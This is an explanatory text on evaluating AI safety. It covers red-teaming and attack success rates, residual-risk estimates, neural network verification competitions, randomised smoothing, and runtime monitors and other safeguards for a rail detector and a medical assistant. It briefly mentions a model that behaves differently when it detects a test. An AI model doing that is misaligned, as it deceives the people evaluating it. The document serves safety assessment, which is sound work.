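A red team is a group of people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. For system B, it might include pharmacists, who know which medicines people confuse, and security specialists. In automated red-teaming, a language model writes the queries and an automatic judge picks out the bad answers, often with feedback that improves later queries. Experts can recognise subtle errors that the judge would miss. A program can try far more queries, but it may spend most of them on variations of one weakness.

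The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss faults, particularly when their access or resources are limited. The results also depend on the team's members, instructions and tools, and on the number of rounds. According to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), repeating the exercise with a team chosen in the same way does not necessarily widen its coverage. If security specialists have already tested system B, a group of children's nurses would probably find more new faults than a second group of them.

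Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeeded. This is not the rate at which a system fails in ordinary use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing attack success rates often does not show which system is safer. For example, one team may allow a single attempt at each request, while another allows 50 and counts the request as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the first team will report a rate of about 1 percent and the second about 40 percent for the same model. Teams also choose different requests and judge the answers differently.

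### What an unsuccessful search is worth

If a red team finds nothing, the system may be good or the team may be bad at searching. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the search succeeds against a system with unacceptable risk, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. An unsuccessful search multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by

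(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the factor is 9. An assessor who thought both possibilities equally likely would now be 90 percent confident that the system is acceptable. If the search succeeds 90 percent of the time against both kinds of system, the factor is 1 and the result provides no evidence. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, even five independent unsuccessful searches together provide less evidence than one search of the first kind. To be informative, a search must therefore succeed often against unacceptable systems and much less often against acceptable ones.

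Kaur's probabilities are illustrations, but a developer can estimate q₁ by planting faults. Suppose a colleague makes 20 versions of system B, each with one hidden fault, such as doubling the dose of a particular medicine when the question mentions a kidney disease. The red team searches each version with the same time, tools and access as in the real exercise, without knowing what the faults are. If it finds 15 of the 20, the estimate of q₁ is 75 percent, and the developer can be 95 percent confident that q₁ is at least 54 percent. With q₀ still at 0.1, an unsuccessful search multiplies the odds by 3.6, or by only about 2 if q₁ is at the lower bound. The developer can estimate q₀ by giving the team versions known to be acceptable.

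Developers can also plant faults to find out how weak a test set is. Kim and colleagues used 101 altered image networks as stand-ins for real faults. The ordinary test pictures detected 44 of them. A second set detected 46, using pictures with small changes that had not affected the original network's answers. Each set missed more than half of the altered networks.

Some teams use the same check to estimate how many real faults remain. If the searchers find 75 percent of the planted faults and also find six real ones, there may be about eight real faults, two of them still undiscovered. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are probably harder.

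### Estimating what the same search would find next

The rule that I. J. Good published for estimating the chance of something new also applies to searches. Suppose system B's developer sorts the failures from 20,000 search tests into kinds, such as "confuses two medicines with similar names", and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure is

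12 / 20,000 = 0.0006

This is about 6 in 10,000, or one new kind in roughly 1,700 further tests. The rule works because any of the 20,000 tests could have come last. A test in that position would have shown a new kind only if no other test had shown the same kind, which is true of 12 tests.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the rule to fuzzing, in which one program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another. After 63.6 million inputs to an image-reading program, 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, after 124.8 million inputs, that chance was below one in a million. The search had found no crashes. Because a crash would also have counted as something new, these figures were upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one. Böhme notes that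 they hold only for inputs that the fuzzing program can generate.

For system B, the estimate of 6 in 10,000 likewise applies only to that search. It is not the chance that a user's next query reveals a new kind of failure, because users ask different questions from the searchers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends this kind of estimate to attackers, but only if their resources are similar to or fewer than the searchers' and their tools are no more efficient.

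The estimate is also uncertain. The number of kinds seen once could easily have been 7 or 18 instead of 12 by chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds however common or rare the kinds are. For 20,000 tests and 95 percent confidence, it only places the true chance of a new kind within 3.6 percentage points of the estimate, so that chance could be almost 3.7 percent.

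A search that learns from its successes causes a further problem, because it becomes more likely to find a particular failure as it goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that ordinary estimators then substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop far too early, when reaching the permitted risk would take orders of magnitude longer. Automated red-teaming often learns this way. A developer can switch off the learning and base the estimate on a fresh batch of tests, but the estimate then applies only to the search in that fixed state.

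The estimate can also be too high if one test reveals several new kinds, as a long conversation with system B might. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, therefore count the tests that contain a kind seen only once, instead of counting the kinds. If the 12 kinds came from three conversations, the estimate falls to 3 in 20,000. In experiments on ordinary software, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's.

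If the search finds no failures, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The zero-failure rule is safer. For 20,000 independent tests from an unchanging search, it gives an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000 on the chance that the next test fails.

### What to do with a failure

Because system B's answers vary, the developer should first repeat the query to see how often it fails. When Cho and colleagues reran each of 99,099 failed tests nine more times, only 28 percent of the tests failed every time.

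The developer then looks for the cause. Terragni notes that a failed test of ordinary software points to a place in the code, while the cause of a language model's error may be spread over billions of parameters. The developer can still vary the query to see what triggers the error. If system B gives a lethal dose for a child of 44 pounds, the developer can try other weights, medicines and wordings, and the same weight in kilograms. Suppose system B makes the error only with pounds, because it sometimes treats them as kilograms. A filter that blocks only the tested question would leave the fault in place. Further training on weights in pounds, or a separate program that converts the units, might remove it.

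The developer then tests the repaired system on new questions of the same kind that nobody used to make the repair. Questions of this kind make up one query in 100,000, so about 11,000 test questions without a failure would show that this kind alone stays within the limit of one severe answer a year. Showing that it accounts for at most a tenth of the limit takes about 110,000 without a failure. Both figures assume that the test questions resemble those that users ask about weights in pounds.

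A fix can also break something that used to work. Developers therefore keep the old failures in a regression suite, a set of tests that they rerun after every change. Zhou recommends such suites for text assistants because a new model version or a change to its instructions can alter the answers even when the rest of the product is unchanged.

The developer should never report the repaired cases as evidence of the overall failure rate. Estimating that rate requires a new random sample. If a failure came from a representative test, the developer should keep it in the result for the version that failed.

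## Proving the absence of failures in part of the input space

A search that finds no failures may have missed one. For a limited set of inputs, a verifier can prove that there are none. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to establish whether the property holds for every input in the region. For system A, the region might be all pictures that differ from one photograph of a track worker by at most one level in each colour value, and the property might be that the detector still reports an obstacle.

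The verifier either proves the property, returns a counterexample (an input in the region for which the property fails) or stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time. A proof covers every input in the region because the verifier calculates limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any of them, so it doesn't have to run the network on each one.

### Bounds on a small network

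Many networks use a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, and the output

y = relu(a − b) + relu(a + b)

Suppose a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between −0.1 and 0.1, and the developer wants to prove that y is always at least 0.7. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, step by step. Both a − b and a + b lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Relu leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the method gives bounds of 0.6 and 1.4 for y. The lower bound is less than 0.7, so it does not prove the claim.

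The property is still true. Because a − b and a + b are both positive, y equals (a − b) + (a + b) = 2a, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval bounds are too loose because they combine the smallest value of a − b, which requires b to be 0.1, with the smallest value of a + b, which requires b to be −0.1, and b cannot have both values at once. In a deep network, the looseness of each layer carries over into the next, and the final bounds may be too wide to prove anything.

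A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the region, a step called branching. If b lies between −0.1 and 0, then a − b is at least 0.4 and a + b is at least 0.3, so y is at least 0.7. The other half gives the same result with the two terms swapped, which proves the property for the whole region.

Stricter properties need more pieces. Cutting the range of b into k equal pieces proves that y is at least 0.8 − 0.2/k, so proving a lower limit of 0.79 takes 20 pieces and proving 0.799 takes 200. When several inputs need splitting, the numbers of pieces for each input multiply. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, and doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour picture gives about 10^925.

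Better verifiers therefore carry formulas through the network instead of single numbers. In the example, the formula keeps b as a variable, so the two b's cancel and the verifier gets the exact range of 0.8 to 1.2 without any splitting. Difficulties begin when a relu's input can be positive or negative. If b could range from −0.5 to 0.5, a − b would range from −0.1 to 1.1, and relu would have a kink inside that range. The verifier then encloses the kinked function between straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at an input of −0.1 to 1.1 at an input of 1.1, and is up to 0.09 too high.

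The verifier can remove that error by treating the positive and negative cases separately, since relu is a straight line in each. Every undecided relu can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could require 2^300, or about 10^90. Usually the bounds settle most of the relus beforehand, and many cases end early. The amount of computation therefore depends on how many relus remain undecided, which can differ greatly between two networks that compute the same function.

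### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in the 2025 ranking. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups called benchmarks. Each question consisted of a network, a region, a property and a time limit, and all tools ran on rented computers of equal cost.

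The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others proportionally fewer, so the maximum was 2,400. α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, won with 2,344.0 points, having also won in 2025. It combines linear bounds with branching on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Two people at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. PyRAT (1,813.6), NeuralSAT (1,725.5) and NNV (1,149.5) followed.

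α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of the questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, settled 46 percent, so nearly half of the questions were fairly easy. The table shows the winner's results on nine of the benchmarks.

| Task | Values per input | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
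| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
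| Small photographs, vision transformers | 3,072 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Networks trained to be provable | 3,072 or more | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Large photographs, VGG16 network | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A tool can settle a question by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. On traffic signs, every settled question ended in a counterexample, so no tool proved any property. Those questions allowed changes of between 1 and 15 levels per colour value.

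The collision-avoidance networks are the clearest success. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and their output is advice on which way to turn. When researchers first posed these questions, the answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. With so few inputs, a region can cover a whole range of flight situations instead of the surroundings of a single example. Another benchmark, on control systems with two to six inputs, covers the entire permitted range of every input, and three tools answered all 12 of its questions.

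The results make VGG16 seem easier to verify than the vision transformers, even though it has about 2,000 times as many parameters. Vision transformers are image networks that use the same basic design as modern language models, including several kinds of curved function that are harder to enclose between straight lines than relu. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, had also left out the questions that a basic bound method could easily prove. There are only 18 VGG16 questions, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. Even if they were a random sample of similar questions, 18 successes would be compatible with the tool failing on up to 15 percent.

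The transformers were also far from modern systems. They had two or three layers and classified only about 60 percent of unchanged pictures correctly.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but usually makes it less accurate. The "networks trained to be provable" in the table are among the best of their kind. One of them classified 83.5 percent of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0 percent of all the photographs that the answer was correct and stayed the same under changes of up to two levels. For changes of up to eight levels, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Across six such networks and 60,000 questions, the tool failed to finish 2,994 questions within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. These error rates are far above system A's limit of one miss in a million, although recognising ten kinds of object in tiny photographs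 is a different task from finding people on a track.

### Wrong verdicts and rounding

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. In the competition, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unanswered question earned none, and a wrong result lost 150. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 94 percent chance of being right. NeuralSAT had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner had one and Vibecheck had none. If NeuralSAT had left those 94 questions unanswered, it would have come third instead of fourth.

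The penalty only works if somebody notices the mistake. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes it, but a false proof is normally discovered only when another tool finds a real counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth and had ten wrong results on other benchmarks, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may be correct, but the α,β-CROWN team had left out most questions with counterexamples when it built the benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues include the team's warning that this benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. Another tool, SobolBox, earned points for 204 "proofs" based on sampling and optimisation, an approach that is unsound according to the tool's own description.

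Two benchmarks address this problem, one containing logic puzzles with known answers, rewritten as networks, and the other containing deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until that is standard, a developer who relies on a proof should at least confirm it with a second tool that works differently.

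Rounding is a harder problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after almost every step, and the result can depend on the processor, the software version and even the order of additions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could be right under the rules.

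In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region. If its output missed the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result against tools that claimed a proof. They call this a compromise, since the reference computer also rounds. A developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that the obstacle score stays at least 0.01 above the alarm threshold, as long as the rounding error is known to be smaller than 0.01. The proof must also be about the version of the network that runs on the train, because engineers often compress a network before installing it, which changes the function it computes.

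### How little one proof covers

Suppose a verifier proves that changing each value of a 32 by 32 colour picture by at most one level never changes the answer. The picture has 3,072 values, and each can fall by one, stay the same or rise by one. The proof therefore covers about

3^3,072 ≈ 10^1,466

pictures, far more than anyone could test. But there are 256^3,072, or about 10^7,398, pictures of this size, so the proof covers a fraction of about 10^−5,932. Repeating it for 60,000 photographs would improve the exponent by less than five.

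Most of the remaining pictures are random noise, so the fraction overstates the problem. The more important limitation is that the next photograph from the same camera almost certainly lies outside every proven region. Between two consecutive frames from a moving train, many pixel values change by far more than one level.

Suppose system A's developer draws 10,000 encounters at random from the operating profile and takes one picture from each. If the verifier proves for every picture that the detector finds the obstacle despite changes of one level, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the share of such pictures that lack this property. The proofs make each test more demanding, because it covers a small region instead of a point, but the developer still needs just as many encounters.

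A verifier can also check a new picture for which nobody knows the right answer, but it can then prove only that the detector's answer would stay the same under small changes. If the detector has missed a person in dark clothing, the proof may show that it misses the person in all 10^1,466 versions of the picture.

Some benchmarks describe the region by real conditions instead. In one, a generator network turns five numbers into a picture of a car ahead. One number sets the distance and the other four vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and verification tools try to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance that went in, or to find a counterexample. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. For system A, a similar proof could cover "a person between 100 and 120 metres away", which means much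 more to a railway engineer than "one level per colour value". But it would apply only to pictures that the generator can produce, and somebody would still have to show that these resemble what the camera records.

Another benchmark covers small camera movements, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties. Typical movements were a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a camera shakes on a moving train.

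### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation requires the details of the network and takes a lot of computation when the network is large. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems. The developer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the model on them and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed model, and not to the original model.

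Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. No change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the smoothed model's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 2.33, and the radius R is 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. Suppose 99 percent of the noisy copies get the answer "obstacle". In the arrangement most favourable to an attacker, a flat boundary separates these copies from the rest and lies 2.33 standard deviations from the picture. If the attacker moves the picture towards the boundary, the share of "obstacle" answers falls, but it stays above half until the picture reaches the boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that takes a change of 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16.

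Length here is Euclidean, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The radius covers changing one colour value from zero to full brightness, but not changing a whole pixel from black to white, which has a length of 1.73. A change as long as the radius, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by less than one level. For this radius, the model has to handle noise of half the full colour range, which hides most of the detail in a photograph.

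The developer has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate can be wrong. If about 690 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence. For system A, a one-in-1,000 chance of a false certificate would be far too high, but reducing it to one in a million takes only about 1,400 copies. Increasing the radius takes far more copies. At 99.9 percent confidence, the radius grows only from 1.16 to about 1.9 even if 100,000 copies all agree.

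*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the leading certification method because it works with large networks of any design. According to the paper, smoothing typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, and it was made for classification, where the model picks one of a fixed set of labels. System A's computer could hardly run its detector that many times for every camera frame.

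*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the model. It reports certifying more pictures, nearly ten times as fast. An assessor would want to know how the error from that simplification affects the certificate. The paper also shows how much older smoothing methods depend on training with noise. On small photographs in ten classes, these methods certified only 7 to 13 percent of the answers of models with ordinary training, which is about as good as guessing. When the models were trained with noise, the best of the older methods certified 69.8 percent at the smallest radius tested and 29.2 percent at the largest.

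Other researchers design networks whose robustness can be proved without sampling. A network has a Lipschitz constant K if its output changes by at most K times the length of any change in the input. If the network separates two classes by the sign of its output f(x), its answer stays the same for all input changes shorter than |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is often very large. With 20 layers of 1.5 each, K is about 3,300, so the guarantee covers only tiny changes.

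Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, therefore build the network from steps that never lengthen a change, such as rotations, so that K is 1. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, the share of pictures with a correct and certified answer was up to 8 percentage points higher than for earlier networks. The guarantee holds in every case, not just with high probability. However, a developer has to choose this design before training, because the guarantee cannot be added to a finished model, and has to give up the attention mechanism of ordinary transformers, for which no simple limit of this kind exists.

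### Certificates for text

A sentence can't change by tiny amounts, so a developer can instead list the permitted changes, such as synonyms for each word. A query of 20 words with ten synonyms each has 11^20, or about 7 × 10^20, versions. Such a list still leaves out most of the ways people rephrase a question.

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, starts with medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. It adds variations with spelling errors, changed words and paraphrases from a language model. Another model converts each variation into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. For each original sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its variations. The verifier must prove that a small network assigns every point in the box to the correct one of two classes.

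Two tools settled all 1,080 questions. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for the other 662, although the networks had been trained specifically to withstand such variations. A counterexample is a point in the box, but there may be no sentence with that embedding. A proof may not cover a new paraphrase, because the paraphrase's embedding may lie outside the box. The tools examine only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that produces the embeddings.

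For system B, such a proof could support a filter that recognises questions about doses, and the benchmark paper suggests uses of this kind. The proof would not show that the assistant answers those questions correctly. To prove that, a verifier would have to follow a model with billions of parameters through hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the next input. The developer would also have to define a correct answer for every question in the region.

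### The dispute over guarantees for AI as a whole

Some researchers want guarantees for entire AI systems and their effects, not only for small regions of inputs. Their proposal, often called guaranteed safe AI, requires a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a formal specification of the outcomes to avoid, and a proof that, within the model, the system's actions keep the probability of those outcomes below a stated limit.

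The best argument for proving the absence of failures is that the alternatives are weak. Tests of practical size cannot confirm limits such as system B's 2.7 severe answers per billion queries, and they provide little evidence about attackers or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. A valid proof would cover all of these, provided they fall within its assumptions.

Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software development. It doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because a small, trustworthy checking program rejects every invalid step and the model can try again. If proofs are easy to produce, people might even be able to rely on programs from an AI they don't trust, by checking the proof that comes with each program.

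The main objection is that harm in the world has no formal specification. "Nobody comes to harm because of the answer" is a clear enough aim for system B, but a mathematical version would have to describe which medicines the user already takes, how the user will understand the answer and what happens in the user's body afterwards. Even the much simpler idea of a person on the track has no satisfactory definition in pixel values. Better proof methods do not help, because they need a specification to start from.

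Specialists in software verification make a similar point about ordinary programs. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that nobody can verify a program without first having a property to check. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have no obvious reason to understate what it can do. They also agree that writing a formal model is an excellent way to find bugs, and cite a case in which an AI model turned existing code into formal models and produced 16 sets of corrections.

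Supporters of guarantees can reply that a specification need not capture all harm. A narrower property may be enough if breaking it is a necessary step towards the harm. Suppose system A runs at 20 metres per second, starts braking one second after the detector reports an obstacle and then slows by 0.8 metres per second every second. It stops within

20 · 1 + 20² / (2 · 0.8) = 270 metres

An engineer can prove that a train which follows these rules never hits a stationary obstacle that the detector reports at least 270 metres ahead. This useful result about the real world needs no definition of a person. However, it depends on the detector reporting the obstacle in time and the brakes working as assumed, which a proof cannot establish. If wet leaves on the rails halve the braking effect, the train needs 520 metres.

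The objection therefore seems to rule out a general guarantee that system B will not harm anyone, but it seems much weaker against guarantees for parts of a system that have simple surroundings. Even then, the developer has to test whether the mathematical model matches the real surroundings. A proof is most useful where that model is much simpler than the AI, as with brakes, and least useful where the model would have to include people's bodies and decisions.

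A recent project on ordinary software shows what can be proved when people can state the property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that call these libraries and show that each one exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

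These guarantees hold for every input under 64 megabytes. There are at least 10^154,000,000 such inputs, compared with the 10^1,466 near-copies of one small picture. Proofs on this scale are possible because a proof can follow the code's structure, and because "reads memory outside its assigned area" can be defined exactly. The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and operating system. They also do not show that the libraries produce correct output, since a program that returned a black rectangle for every photograph would never crash.

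A developer can use the same approach for the ordinary software around a model. If system B passes weights in pounds to a separate conversion program, the developer can prove that the program returns the right number of kilograms for every weight it accepts. The developer still has to test whether the assistant passes on the weight the user typed and then uses the result in its answer.

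## Safeguards that lower the reliance on the model

System A's detector may miss at most one obstacle in a million, and confirming this by testing takes about 3 million encounters. However, the limit applies to obstacle detection as a whole, so other parts of the system can make up for a weaker model.

*Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on software products that use machine learning, advises developers to treat every trained model as an unreliable component and to plan for its mistakes. It explains the use of safeguards with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a gas tank. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the higher pressure makes the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets high makes even a tank with thinner walls safe. Safeguards make mistakes too, and most safeguards sometimes stop the system from working.

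### Narrowing the operating domain

A model may do well in most conditions and badly in a few. Suppose system A's detector misses 0.5 obstacles in a million in ordinary weather and 100 in a million in snow, and 1 percent of obstacles appear in snow. Its overall miss rate is about 1.5 in a million, which is too high. Not running the train in snow would lower the rate to 0.5 in a million.

A person or an automatic system has to recognise the snow. This could be a runtime monitor, a separate check on inputs or outputs during use that can block them or trigger a fallback. If the monitor fails to detect 10 percent of the snow, the miss rate is about 0.6 in a million, which still meets the limit. If it also reports snow during 2 percent of ordinary weather, the train loses nearly 3 percent of its running time, about two-thirds of it to false alarms.

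A monitor needs measurable limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define such limits for a self-parking car. They trace the conditions that contribute to a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and give each condition a unit, such as metres of visibility for fog and centimetres per hour for rain. While the car drives, a network of linked probabilities combines these measurements with evidence about the model and its data to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly.

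A program also learned more exact limits from simulated drives, and some of the results look wrong. At high speed in heavy rain, one pair of rules places the car inside its operating domain when the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside when it is higher. If that value is visibility in metres, as elsewhere in the paper, clearer air would take the car out of its domain. An engineer should therefore review learned limits before a monitor enforces them.

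A speed restriction may be less disruptive than a ban. With the braking figures used earlier, system A needs 270 metres to stop from 20 metres per second but about 73 metres from 10, so it could still run at the lower speed in fog with 150 metres of visibility. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) limit their design for driverless freight trains to 120 km/h in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, because they know of no reliable failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains. They would also keep a driver on trains carrying dangerous goods.

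### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No description of the operating domain can list every object that might end up on a railway, so another kind of monitor compares each new picture with the training pictures. It usually compares the values they produce inside the network, and it raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The alarm could stop the train for a sofa that the detector doesn't recognise as an obstacle.

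In an earlier example, rare kinds made up 1 percent of obstacles and the detector missed half of them, or 0.5 percent of all obstacles. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these misses lowers the rate to 0.05 percent, which is still 500 times the limit. The monitor also raises false alarms. If it checks one picture a second and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, the train stops unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. Making the monitor less sensitive, so that it raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000, reduces this to about once in 28 hours, but it will also miss more unfamiliar objects.

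The 90 percent is hard to establish, because developers can only measure it on unfamiliar objects they have collected. The monitor may also miss an adversarial example, which looks almost exactly like a familiar picture. *Safety* describes robustness checks during operation for such cases, but these checks take a lot of computing and, like the proofs described earlier, cannot show that a stable answer is right.

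### Letting the model abstain

A system can also decline to answer when the model's output is uncertain, for instance when all the probabilities are about equal. But networks can be wrong even when their confidence is high, so the developer has to determine how much confidence to require before the system answers. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from examples.

The developer collects n examples with known answers that the model has not trained on. Each example gets a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. For a new input, the system calculates this score for every possible answer, treating each in turn as the right one, and discards the answers that score above the threshold. If exactly one answer remains, the system gives it; otherwise it abstains.

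To keep the right answer in at least a share 1 − α of cases, the developer sorts the n scores from low to high and takes the one at position

k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 examples and an α of 1 percent, k is 990, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance that the system discards the right answer is at most 1 in 100.

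System A can answer "obstacle" or "clear", and the dangerous mistake is to discard "obstacle" when there is one. The developer can therefore use only examples with obstacles, and let the train proceed only when the system discards "obstacle". For an α of one in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 examples. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no threshold is usable and the train never moves.

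Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the collections of examples the developer might have drawn. With 999,999 examples, there is a 37 percent chance that this particular threshold leads to more than one miss in a million, and a 5 percent chance that it leads to more than three. By the zero-failure rule, a million tests without a miss give the same bound of three in a million, so conformal prediction does not reduce the number of obstacles the developer needs.

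The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so a system can meet it and still always fail on a small group of them. Errors can also be concentrated in the inputs the system answers. Suppose a model sorts system B's queries by urgency, includes the right category among its options 99 percent of the time, and narrows the options to one category for 40 percent of queries. If all the errors are in that 40 percent, the error rate there is 2.5 percent. The guarantee no longer holds on a new railway line or with new users, because the inputs come from a different source.

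With a stricter α, the system rules out "obstacle" in fewer pictures of empty track, so the train stops more often. If system B abstained on 5 percent of its queries, it would leave 50,000 queries a day unanswered.

### Simple limits on outputs

A short program with fixed rules can catch some wrong outputs without interpreting the input. For system B, the program could look up each medicine in a pharmacist's table and block any dose above the maximum. This would catch an overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point, however the user had worded the question.

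The developer can prove that the program blocks every number above the maximum, but the program also has to find the number. It can convert "two tablets every four hours" into a dose only if it knows the strength of the tablets. A dose below the general maximum can also still kill a small child. If system B would otherwise give one lethal dose in ten million queries, or about 36 a year, a rule that stops 95 percent of them leaves about two a year, which is still above the system's limit of one severe answer a year.

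The rule would also block some correct answers, such as those about patients who need unusually high doses of painkillers. System B receives about 1,000 dose questions a day, so blocking one correct answer in 1,000 would affect about one person a day.

Fixed rules can cover most of a train's control system. Peleska and colleagues confine AI to perception and leave planning, control and braking to conventional software, which engineers can certify under existing railway standards. This software can enforce signals and speed limits regardless of the detector's output. It could also treat a detected obstacle as present for two seconds after detection stops, which prevents errors from flickering detections but makes each false alarm last longer. These rules don't help when the detector misses a person entirely.

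### A second channel

A channel is a sensor together with the software that interprets its data. Suppose system A has two channels and brakes if either reports an obstacle. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of

0.001 · 0.001 = 10^−6

This meets the limit. By the zero-failure rule, each channel needs only about 3,000 tests without a failure, or 3,700 for both bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence.

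The calculation fails if the channels often miss the same obstacles. A common-cause failure is a failure of several safeguards at once for the same reason, such as mud across the front of the train. If each channel misses a share p of obstacles, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, the pair misses about

β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

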